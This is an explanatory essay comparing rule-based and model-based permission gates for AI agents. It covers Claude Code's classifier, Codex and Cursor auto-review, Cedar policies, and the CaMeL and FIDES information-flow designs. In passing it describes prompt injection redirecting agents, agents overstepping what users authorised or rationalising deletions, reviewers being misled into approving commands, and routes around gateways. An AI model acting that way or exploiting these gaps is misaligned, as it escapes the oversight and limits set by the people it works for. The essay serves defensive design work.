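# Should learned risk scores decide what an AI agent may do?

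## What does it mean for a risk score to gate an agent's permissions?

An AI agent is software that uses a model, usually a large language model, to choose and carry out actions toward a goal. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can send an email, delete a file or transfer money, often with nobody watching each step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists permissions among an agent's key attributes, along with its goals, model and tools.

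A tool call is a single action that an agent asks to take beyond producing text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts reading a record as a tool call, as well as changing one. The paper also distinguishes authentication, which establishes which agent is making a request, from authorization, which settles whether that agent may do this particular thing on this person's behalf. A permission is a standing authorization decision, and the gate applies it to each tool call before the call runs. The gate can allow the call, block it, or hold it until a person approves.

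Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, compares each invoice with the company's orders, and makes a tool call asking the bank's payment system to send the money. The gate applies the company's two written rules to that call. It allows payments to suppliers the company has paid before without further checks, and it holds the first payment to any new supplier until a clerk approves it. An invoice for $1,800 then arrives from a supplier the company has never paid. The invoice may be honest, it may be fake, or it may contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in content to redirect an agent that reads it.

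The Australian guidance describes a scenario with a similar agent, which manages procurement approvals. The organisation gives it broad access to financial systems and email, and evaluates those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then approve payments through the agent, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the requests. Checking every call partly addresses this weakness, since the gate tests the payment as well as the identity of the agent requesting it, but it is harder to decide what to test the payment against.

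### Scores and their errors

A learned risk score is an estimate of how dangerous an action is, made by a model trained on data. For the invoice agent, the data might be several years of payments with the fraudulent ones marked. Surapani and colleagues list factors that should affect a score for agents in general: the kind of action, the sensitivity of what it touches, any influence from untrusted content, the chain through which the agent got its authority, and departures from the agent's usual behaviour. The $1,800 payment sends money to an unfamiliar account based on an outside email, which raises the score, but the modest amount and a matching order lower it. Suppose the model estimates a 2% risk of fraud.

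A gate can't act on a score until someone sets a threshold, the value at which the gate changes its response. If the threshold is 5%, for example, a score of 2% counts as low. Some models return only "permit" or "deny", which is a score with a threshold already applied. The people who run the gate can change that hidden threshold only indirectly, by rewording the model's instructions or retraining it.

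Suppose the agent requests 1,000 payments in a month and four are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all actions that are actually dangerous, is 0.4%. If the gate stops three of the four, the one it pays is a miss, and the miss rate (or false-negative rate) is 25%. If it also stops 30 of the 996 honest payments, those are false blocks, and the false-block rate (or false-positive rate) is about 3%. Because honest payments far outnumber fraudulent ones, the gate stops ten honest payments for every fraudulent one it catches. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an AI developer's account of one such gate, describes how the two rates trade off in practice. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest payments.

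A risk score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency. Of every 100 payments scored at 2%, about two should prove fraudulent. If the company finds ten, the actual risk is five times the score, and whoever chose the 5% threshold relied on scores that were too low. But good calibration does not make a score useful. A model that gave every payment in that month a score of 0.4% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish fraudulent invoices from honest ones.

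### Five roles for one score

The same 2% score can release the payment or have no effect on it, depending on how engineers connect the score to the gate. Han (2026) makes a similar point about credit in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*: an agent that summarises an applicant's file may run on the same model as one that denies the loan, but only the denial leaves the lender with an automated decision to explain and defend. The table shows what happens to the $1,800 invoice under five arrangements, with a score of 30% for comparison.

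| Role of the score | Invoice scored at 2% | Invoice scored at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | Clerk decides without seeing the score, which goes into a log | The same |
| Shown to a human | Clerk decides with "2%" beside the invoice | Clerk decides with "30%" beside the invoice |
| Able to block or escalate, never to allow | Clerk decides, as the written rule requires | Gate blocks the payment or demands a further approval |
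| One condition inside a written rule | Gate pays, because the other conditions also hold | Clerk decides |
| Able to grant | Gate pays | Clerk decides |

A company can test a gate before relying on it by only logging the scores. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends the same for written policies, advising companies to run them in log-only mode on live traffic first and enforce them once the recorded decisions look right. A score shown to the clerk is still advisory, because it cannot allow or block anything by itself. Its effect depends on whether the clerk weighs it against the invoice or simply follows it.

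A restrict-only gate lets a risk score add restrictions to what the rules allow, but not remove any. The new supplier's invoice goes to the clerk even if its score is low, because the rule sends it there. With a familiar supplier, the rule would pay automatically, but a score of 30% can stop the payment. Surapani and colleagues recommend this use. They say a score may determine whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra logging or a step-up check (an additional approval when risk looks high), but must not replace fixed checks on constraints that the organisation treats as non-negotiable. *RATION* (2026), a design for risk-based access control, has a milder version. It blocks any call that breaks a hard rule, but a call that takes some measured quantity past a behavioural threshold only waits while the agent rereads the user's request and either drops the call or proposes it again.

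A score can be one condition in a written rule. For example, a company might let an agent pay a new supplier without approval if the invoice is under $2,000, it matches an order, and the score is below 5%. A low score helps release the payment, but only if the other conditions are met. The model's task is almost the same as in a granting gate. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model infers attributes of a request, which are then used to make an access-control decision. The paper compares this with a guard that answers "permit" or "deny" directly, and the two prompts differ only in the output they require.

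A granting gate uses the score without the other conditions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, gives a formal version in which an action runs if and only if its quantified risk stays below the system's current level of trust. The written rule with a score in it and the granting gate both pay the $1,800 invoice. If the amount rises to $18,000 and the score stays at 2%, the written rule sends the invoice to the clerk, while the granting gate still pays it.

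The two kinds of score therefore have different consequences when they are wrong. A mistaken restrict-only score either makes the company pay an honest supplier late or leaves it with the protection its rules already gave, assuming the clerks have not grown careless because the score exists. When a granting score rates a bad payment as safe, the company sends money that a clerk would have had a chance to stop.

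### Repeatable, checkable and correct

People who favour written rules usually describe them as deterministic and describe models as probabilistic. The word "deterministic" is slippery, because it bundles several properties. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, sets out a gate made of written rules and defines determinism as the same decision for the same inputs, then adds that no model takes part in the evaluation. Those are separate requirements. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a similar gate, formalises only the repetition. Let A be the action, P the policies in force and S the relevant state of the system. For any two evaluations,

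Eval₁(A, P, S) = Eval₂(A, P, S).

A model can pass this test if we freeze its weights, fix the threshold at 5%, and treat both as part of P. The $1,800 invoice then gets the same 2% score and the same answer every time. Simple statistical models, like those banks have long used to score transactions, routinely behave this way.

Getting repeatable answers from a large language model is harder, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to an engineering fault that can be fixed. Commercial services give varying answers to the same question even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. Computers round off when they add numbers, so the order of addition affects the total. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals, although the exact sum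 is zero. Inside a language-model service, the order depends on how many requests the server processes together, and therefore on other customers' traffic. The remedy is to write the calculations so that the number of requests processed together doesn't affect the result, which makes them somewhat slower.

Repeatability also doesn't guarantee that an updated model will make the same decision. Han describes a routine model refresh that moved one credit applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross a policy threshold. That does not violate the equation in *Faramesh*, because the refresh changed P and so, in effect, the rule, although nobody wrote the change down.

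A system can also give the same answer every time and be wrong. In one of Han's studies, on real credit applications, a system was perfectly reproducible but had lost the ability to distinguish between cases. Written rules can be consistently wrong too. *MasterControl Seventeen Every Time* (2026), which describes a deterministic system for data analysis, concedes that a registered policy can be substantively wrong, and that determinism only makes the result replayable and open to inspection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a rule that allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had rules that amounted to nearly the same thing. Those rules gave the same answer every time, but many of the users who wrote them probably hadn't meant to permit so much.

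A gate made of written rules differs usefully from a learned one in that people can state, predict and check in advance what it will allow. Uchibeke's rules use only comparisons and checks against finite lists, with no loops or recursion, so a reader can work out their consequences without running them. A treasurer who reads "first payments to new suppliers need a clerk's approval" learns something about every future invoice, including kinds nobody has thought of. A frozen model scores invoices one at a time, so the company can test a million of them and still have no short description of the ones that score below 5%, while an attacker needs to find only one of those.

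How easily a rule or score can be checked is a matter of degree, and a scorecard with five published weights is easier to check than four hundred overlapping rules. A rule is also only as checkable as the facts it uses. Surapani and colleagues warn that a rule engine may rely on attributes "produced by the very model it governs". If the agent itself reports whether a supplier is new, the rule about new suppliers protects very little. The company's payment ledger is a much better source. WorkOS's *Why deterministic policies break down for AI agents* (2026) argues that most cases that seem to need a model's judgment are missing a fact of this sort. For example, whether an agent may delete a document can depend on who owns it, which a system can look up. WorkOS accepts that some cases remain, such as an action that satisfies every rule and still defeats the purpose of the task.

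### Three positions

Some argue that risk scores should never authorise an agent's actions. Oracle builds on the principle that an agent never approves its own action, which alone would still allow a separate model to approve it. WorkOS rules that out too. It would let a model flag, score or propose actions, but argues that putting a second model in front of the first gives an attacker another model to manipulate. AWS and Uchibeke also want a deterministic check outside the agent before each call. Both AWS and Uchibeke's employer, APort, offer policy gates.

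The opposing view is that model judgment is the best gate available. Anthropic, also arguing for its own product, points out that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, which suggests that many have stopped reading them, while a model that compares each action with the user's request does not tire. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its gate also applies most written permission rules before the model runs, and the model is designed never to approve certain categories of action.

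On the third view, scores may gate an agent's permissions within limits set by rules. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is close to this view. It says only designers and operators should decide when an action needs human approval, but it also recommends giving agents trust scores, which fall when their behaviour looks abnormal. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) argue in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that neither rules nor model judgment is enough alone. Their example policy blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. They also let a model flag risky plans for review or trigger stricter rules. The example policy would block the $1,800 payment whatever its score.

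## Which systems already let a score or a model decide?

Proposals to let a risk estimate decide access are older than AI agents, and an influential one concerned people reading classified documents. The American classification system compares labels. Someone with a Secret clearance may read the Secret documents their job requires, but not Top Secret ones.

In December 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, called for a different classification system in its report *Horizontal Integration*. The panel found classification labels so rigid that people worked around them, according to Secrecy News' *JASON PANEL CALLS FOR "RADICAL CHANGE" OF CLASSIFICATION SYSTEM* (2004). Military users in Iraq treated Predator drone images as unclassified and improvised ways to protect them. Others underclassified documents to make them easier to carry between meetings.

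JASON's alternative is to decide how much loss the country can tolerate, such as a certain number of secret documents a year, and then share information until the risk reaches that limit. The limit has to be above zero because every operation carries some risk. JASON thought existing systems were wrong to minimise risk.

The panel also wanted to rate the risk of each act of access. It argued that showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy, even though the document's label is the same (The Washington Times, 2004). JASON suggested measuring such risks in tokens, with one token equal to the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*), and employees might get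 a fresh supply each year.

### A formula for the price of access

JASON did not explain how to calculate what an access should cost. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, proposed a formula. The authors, from IBM and the Department of Defense, define the risk of letting someone read a document as the expected loss:

risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure

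The value comes from the document's sensitivity level, since each level typically stands for about ten times as much damage as the one below. The probability P combines two ways in which a secret can get out. P₁ is the chance that the reader gives in to temptation and leaks it. P₂ covers slips of the tongue, and it counts only the part of that chance that the organisation is unwilling to accept, given how much the reader needs the information. The chance that at least one of the two happens is

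P = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂

The traditional rules fit this formula if P₁ and P₂ can only be 0 or 1. A reader with sufficient clearance then counts as no risk at all, and a reader one level short counts as certain to leak. Cheng and colleagues let the probabilities vary between those extremes. For a reader with clearance level s and a document with sensitivity level o, they calculate a temptation index T and convert it into a probability:

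T = a^(o − s) / (m − o)

P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − c)))

The number a (greater than 1) sets how fast temptation grows with each level the reader is below the document. The number m is a level higher than any document's. Temptation grows to infinity as a document's level approaches m, because the authors think a machine should not make decisions about such documents. The probability of a leak is 50% when T = c, and k sets how sharply it rises around that point.

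This example uses invented settings: a = 10, m = 5, k = 0.5, c = 10, a value of 10^o, and no risk of slips.

| Reader's clearance | Document's level | T | P₁ | Value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1,000 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.1% | 10,000 | 110 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | about 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first two readers have sufficient clearance, so the traditional rule would grant both access. The formula gives the second reader about twelve times the risk of the first, mostly because the second reader's document is worth more.

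The organisation allows any access with a risk below a soft boundary, say 200, and denies any above a hard boundary, say 8,000. In the bands between them, it allows access but takes a precaution, such as closer auditing, a sandbox, or a deduction from the reader's personal "risk credit". The third reader falls in this range and would use 4,800 of their credit, the amount by which the risk exceeds the soft boundary. The organisation periodically reviews what people achieved with the risk they took and adjusts their credit. The total risk from such exceptions cannot exceed the sum of everyone's credit.

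Between the two boundaries, this is a granting gate, because a moderate score lets people read documents that the old rule would have kept from them. The hard boundary depends on the same score, so if the formula underestimates the risk a reader poses, a dangerous request can fall below the hard boundary as easily as below the soft one. A rule based on a separate fact, such as a ban on taking paper copies out of the building, would still apply.

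Cheng and colleagues score requests using a formula anyone can read, with settings chosen by hand rather than learned from data. They admit that the probabilities are guesses, and require only that the probabilities rise with the risk index. The scores may therefore rank requests sensibly without being calibrated, in which case the cap on expected loss doesn't reliably limit the true expected loss. They reply that every access decision is a guess about the future, and that traditional rules merely hide the guess.

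System S, an IBM prototype for analysing large streams of data, included the model but applied it only to human readers. Fixed rules governed the programs inside the system and barred them from reading above their level, whatever the risk score might have been.

Later researchers extended the idea of a risk budget but still applied it to people. In one scheme, each role an employee used drew on a budget that expired every round, which gave employees a reason to choose less powerful roles. Parkinson and colleagues worry that people would find it a burden to keep comparing how much of the budget each role uses, that employees might use up what was left before it expired, and that the incentive to save depended on their fear of an audit. Software can make these comparisons before every action without tiring, but the threat of an audit doesn't deter it, so something outside the agent has to enforce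 the budget.

*RATION* proposes a system, not yet tested in practice, that lets an agent lease extra authority from a budget that refills over time. The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as handling untrusted input and sensitive data while also having a channel to the outside world. An agent with one of those three properties pays 1.5 times the base price, and an agent with two pays 3 times. A fixed rule refuses any request that would give an agent all three, whatever its budget, before the system calculates a price. The system also keeps running totals of some quantities.

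### Scores for logins and for agents' identities

Score-based access entered mainstream security guidance with *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Zero trust" means that a system does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the organisation's network. A "trust algorithm" evaluates requests using information about the requester, the device, the resource and current threats.

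NIST describes two kinds of trust algorithm. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition set for that resource. A score-based algorithm weights each source of information, combines the sources into a confidence level, and grants access if that level exceeds the resource's threshold. Otherwise, the system can refuse the request or reduce the privileges, for example by letting someone read a file but not change it.

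Required criteria and weighted scores differ mainly in whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose an accountant logs in with a hardware key from a laptop that lacks the latest security update. A system that requires an updated laptop locks the accountant out. In a weighted score, the hardware key may outweigh the missing update. This avoids wrongly blocking the accountant, but it may also let an attacker who fails one check compensate by doing well on others.

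Among the five roles, a score-based trust algorithm is a granting gate, though the organisation may set its weights by hand rather than learn them from data. A criteria-based algorithm can include a learned score as one of its conditions. NIST also distinguishes algorithms that judge each request alone from those that consider recent history. For example, if someone in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, an algorithm that considers history can raise an alert when the number passes 100, even if each request looks normal by itself.

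Microsoft Entra, a service that companies use to manage logins and permissions, gives AI agents their own identities and rates their risk from their behaviour. An agent that suddenly signs in far more often than usual, for instance, may get a higher rating. Before an agent can open a mailbox or a file store, it needs a token, a temporary digital pass. An administrator can write a policy that refuses tokens to agents with a high risk rating.

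Entra uses the score only to restrict access. It makes this decision when the agent requests a token, so the decision is not based on the particular email or payment the agent will send later.

When a person's login looks risky, Entra can demand a step-up check, such as a confirmation on the person's phone. For agents, Entra can only allow or block. A step-up check works because someone who steals a password usually lacks the owner's phone or fingerprint. An agent has neither, and whoever takes over the machine that stores its credentials may be able to use any others stored there. Without a middle option, a false block can stop the agent's work until a person investigates, which gives administrators a reason to block only at the highest risk rating.

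An extra identity check would not catch prompt injection, because a misled agent still has valid credentials. The gate needs to check whether the user wanted the action. Coding agents have used permission prompts for that kind of check, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor now let a second model answer many of them.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval before most edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, which Anthropic described in an engineering post on 25 March 2026, a separate model called the classifier reviews actions instead of the user.

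Auto mode became the default in stages. Anthropic made it the starting mode for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and left it optional for large organisations and for customers who use the model through cloud providers. By early December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, from version 2.1.283 of the software onwards. Users and administrators can still choose another mode.

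Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. For each tool call, the software first checks the written permission rules. A deny rule blocks a matching action and an ask rule prompts the developer, and the classifier can't override either. An allow rule normally lets the action run without review. So if the developer has allowed the exact command that runs the project's tests, the agent can run them any number of times.

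Auto mode suspends allow rules that are too broad, such as permission to run any shell command or any Python script. Anthropic explains that if those rules stayed in force, the commands most able to cause damage would never reach the classifier. The company calls its list of suspended rules a best effort and expects it to be incomplete. An organisation can also suspend the narrow rules for shell commands, so that the classifier reviews nearly all of them. This adds a delay before each command.

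If no rule settles the matter, the software checks whether the action only reads information or edits a file inside the project folder. Most such actions go ahead without review. This saves time on most ordinary programming, and developers can inspect the edits afterwards with version control, which records changes to a project. However, writes to a small set of protected locations, including the agent's own configuration, go to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them.

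The agent may write a script in an unreviewed edit and run it later. The classifier's instructions therefore require it to judge what a command will actually do, taking into account the contents of any script the agent wrote earlier.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests. In the design Anthropic published in March, the classifier works in two stages. The model first answers yes or no with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs; otherwise, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the system uses the slower reasoning only on the few that are flagged.

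The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flags, so it can release a harmless action but can't catch a dangerous one that the first stage allowed. It can also mistakenly release a dangerous action that the first stage flagged. Adding careful reasoning in the second stage therefore reduces false blocks but somewhat increases misses, and Anthropic's measurements show both effects.

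### What the classifier weighs and what it cannot see

Anthropic's classifier applies its rules in order of precedence. Hard denies come first, and neither exceptions nor the user's wishes can override them. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, or sending code or secrets to an outsider. Soft denies cover destructive actions such as a force-push, a command that overwrites a project's shared history. An allow exception or an explicit request from the user, such as asking the agent to force-push this branch, can override a soft deny. A general request to clean up the repository does not authorise a force-push.

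Despite their name, the hard denies depend on the classifier's judgment, so they are not deterministic. They are written in ordinary language, and the classifier has to decide whether an upload counts as exfiltration before the rule applies. If it wrongly decides that the upload does not, the rule will not block it, even though it has top precedence. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells administrators to use the deny rules that the software applies before it consults the model.

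The same distinction applies to limits that a user states in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes it would otherwise allow. However, it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long session to save space, while a written deny rule is not lost this way.

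The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It does not receive what the agent wrote about its own actions. An agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved it, and a classifier given that explanation might allow the deletion.

The software also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page or the contents of a file that the agent opened. Planted instructions usually arrive in these results, so removing the results keeps most of those instructions from influencing the classifier. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the results anyway, because an action such as sending passwords to an unfamiliar website is wrong whether or not a web page told the agent to do it.

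Withholding this material makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic tested alternatives before accepting this drawback. Including the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic reported on only 52 real overeager actions, so these comparisons are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

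Anthropic has since restored a few facts from trusted sources to the classifier's input. For example, before running a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether such work exists and passes the answer to the classifier. Like the payment ledger in the invoice example, this check does not rely on what the agent says.

A second model scans tool results before the agent reads them. If it suspects a prompt injection, it adds a warning to the text, but the agent still receives the result. This score is advisory, though the advice goes to the agent rather than to a person. Auto mode's classifier can block individual actions by subagents, helpers to which the main agent delegates tasks. If it finds a problem in a subagent's full history at the end, however, it likewise only attaches a warning to the results.

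### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is notified and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, the action does not run.

Some sessions, such as an overnight job on a server, have no user to prompt. In March, Anthropic's design ended such a session when it reached the limit. According to the later documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. An unattended agent can therefore keep proposing actions past the point where an attended one would have had to prompt the user.

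These limits count refusals. Anthropic describes no running total of the risk from actions the classifier approves, which JASON's tokens and IBM's risk credit were meant to limit. Someone who wants to cap the combined effect of many approved actions has to do it elsewhere, for example with a spending limit on the account the agent uses.

The classifier is a granting gate for most of the actions it reviews, because its approval replaces a person's. It is a restrict-only gate for protected files, where it can block a change that an allow rule would have let through. If an organisation adds many deny and ask rules, the classifier becomes more like one condition in a written policy. Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial safety improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully read every prompt.

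### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. The agent can read files, edit those in permitted folders and run commands inside the sandbox without approval. By default, the sandbox has no network access. The agent has to request approval for anything outside these limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends most of these requests to a second Codex agent, the reviewer, instead of to the user. Requests to operate other applications through the computer's screen still go to the user.

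*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the division of labour between a sandbox and a reviewer with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. These figures show how rarely the system interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were safe.

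Trębacz and colleagues argue for using a separate reviewer even when both agents run on similar models. The main agent is trained to finish the task, so it may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should cross the boundary, and OpenAI can test and improve that decision separately from the agent's programming.

The reviewer's condensed record of the session can include much of what Anthropic hides from its classifier, such as tool results and the agent's visible messages to the user, but not the agent's private reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing. It could therefore find out where the name "abc123" came from. But text planted in a tool result can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report finding cases in testing where someone could mislead the reviewer into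 approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. It may continue only by a materially safer route; otherwise it must stop and ask. The turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten among its last 50 reviews. The user can approve one exact action that the reviewer denied, but the retry goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer treats the approval as evidence and can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

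OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning the setting on does not enlarge the sandbox, but the reviewer can still permit individual actions outside it, and Anthropic's classifier has the same power over most actions. The sandbox limits how often that matters. A mistaken approval can do harm outside the sandbox, but an agent without approval stays confined, however persuasive its reasons are. Actions inside the sandbox get no review, so the design depends on keeping valuable things out of the agent's reach there. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary before they teach the reviewer to approve more.

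The code editor Cursor has a similar granting gate, also called Auto-review, and has made it the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a small model reviews actions that the user's list of allowed commands and the sandbox have not already settled. It is more lenient when little is at stake. Like OpenAI's reviewer, it can investigate before it decides, for example by opening a script that the agent wants to run. If it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent often finds a narrower way to proceed.

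Gomes and McPeak also ran the same test cases repeatedly to see whether the model returned the same decision each time. When a case came out as "allow" six times and "block" four times, the cause was usually a vague policy or prompt, and they made the wording more precise until the answers became more consistent.

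## What can a deterministic policy guarantee, and where does the guarantee stop?

A reference monitor is a checkpoint that every request in a computer system has to pass through. James Anderson set out three requirements for one in a 1972 report to the US Air Force. It must check every access. The programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it. It must also be small enough to test and analyse completely, so that people can be sure it works.

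A language model can meet the first requirement if the software always calls it before an action runs. It has trouble meeting the other two. Text that reaches the model can change its answer even if an attacker can't change its weights. Nobody can examine billions of weights to determine which requests the model would approve.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* applies the same reasoning to agents. A model can affect the outside world only through tool calls that other software carries out. AWS therefore tells engineers to treat the model as untrusted and put the check between the agent and its tools. Its AgentCore Gateway sits there and blocks every call that no policy allows.

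The gateway checks only the calls that go through it. If the invoice agent also has the bank password and an open internet connection, it can pay people without going through the gateway. No policy language can prevent this, because it depends on which credentials and network access the company gives the agent.

### A rule for the invoice agent

AgentCore's policies use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorization rules. The invoice company's policy might look like this, with a $10,000 limit added and the gateway's address shortened:

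```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___pay_invoice",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"invoice-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 10000 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___pay_invoice",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"invoice-gateway"
)
unless {
  ["S-104", "S-219", "S-377"].contains(context.input.supplierId)
};
```

The first rule permits payments of up to $10,000. The second forbids payments to any supplier not on a list that the company copies from its payment ledger. In Cedar, a forbid rule overrides every permit rule, so the gate refuses payment of the new supplier's $1,800 invoice. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so the company needs separate software to pass the refused payment to the clerk.

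In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) model the language in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They prove that Cedar denies requests by default, that forbid rules always override permit rules, and that the same request, data and policies always produce the same decision. Companies run a version written in Rust, which the team compared with the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs. The proofs cover the design, so confidence that the running code behaves the same way depends on this testing.

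The company can also prove properties of its two rules. Software translates the rules into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a request that they would allow and that names a supplier outside the list. The solver either proves that no such request exists or returns one as a counterexample. Cutler and colleagues kept Cedar simple enough that the solver can always answer such questions in principle, and in their examples it took 75 milliseconds on average.

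The same method shows how an edit changes what a policy allows. In an example from AWS, a shop refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition so that the refusal applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and the analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive, even though the longer rule looks stricter.

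These proofs concern the request as the agent wrote it. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary AgentCore rule can use only the tool's input fields and the caller's identity as context. Suppose the payment tool takes the supplier's number and the bank account as separate inputs. The agent could then name a familiar supplier and an unfamiliar account, and the payment would satisfy both rules. The company can prevent this by having the payment tool look up the supplier's account in the ledger.

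A rule can also differ from what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", then a rule that permits amounts below 500, which would reject a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but a solver can catch such a mismatch only if someone has also stated the requirement in a form the solver can use.

Some useful rules depend on what happened earlier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that lets an agent send money only to an account that a lookup tool returned within the past hour. Another blocks transfers once their total over five minutes reaches 3,000. But AWS cautions that such limits cover only a single session and aren't a hard barrier against a determined caller.

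### Tracking where data came from

The supplier rule produces the same result whether the agent is paying because its user asked or because it followed an instruction in an email. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, are intended to make the result depend on where the instruction came from.

In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, a planning model writes out the agent's steps from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any outside content. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that both CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted data away from the planning model and have a second model, which can't call tools, read it instead. Text in an invoice can supply a value to one of CaMeL's planned steps, and that value may be false, but the text can't add a step. This guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the planner can foresee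 what the task needs.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft that attaches two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Combined data carries the restrictions of all its sources. Anything made partly from untrusted data is therefore untrusted, and if Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file while Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

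FIDES checks two basic policies before a tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, must have a trusted origin. If a call sends data out, every recipient must be on the list of permitted readers.

The first policy would stop the invoice agent if applied naively. Once the planning model has read an email from outside, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including requests to pay. FIDES therefore stores the email under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. The second model can extract the amount into another variable, which the planner passes to the payment tool without seeing the amount. If the planner needs to know something about the email, it can ask for a yes-or-no answer. A policy may allow that much influence from an untrusted source, because a single yes or no can hardly carry an instruction.

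The amount in an emailed invoice still has an untrusted label. If the company requires every input to a payment to be trusted, the agent can't pay that amount. If the company accepts an untrusted amount, whoever sent the email chooses how much the company pays. The agent can avoid this problem by taking the amount from the company's own purchase order, when one exists.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps the agent might carry out, and let g be the effect of those steps on stored data. If two versions of the data, d₁ and d₂, agree on everything public (written =L), they must still agree on it afterwards:

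if d₁ =L d₂, then g(d₁) =L g(d₂)

The steps therefore can't copy a secret into a public place. But the property compares the same steps on different data, so it doesn't cover what an outsider may learn from which steps the agent takes. If the agent emails a supplier only when the company's balance is above a certain level, a supplier who gets an email can learn something about the balance. Timing can also leak information. A stronger guarantee would cover the choice of steps, but Costa and colleagues think it would in effect stop the agent from using any tool with public effects after using one that may read secrets.

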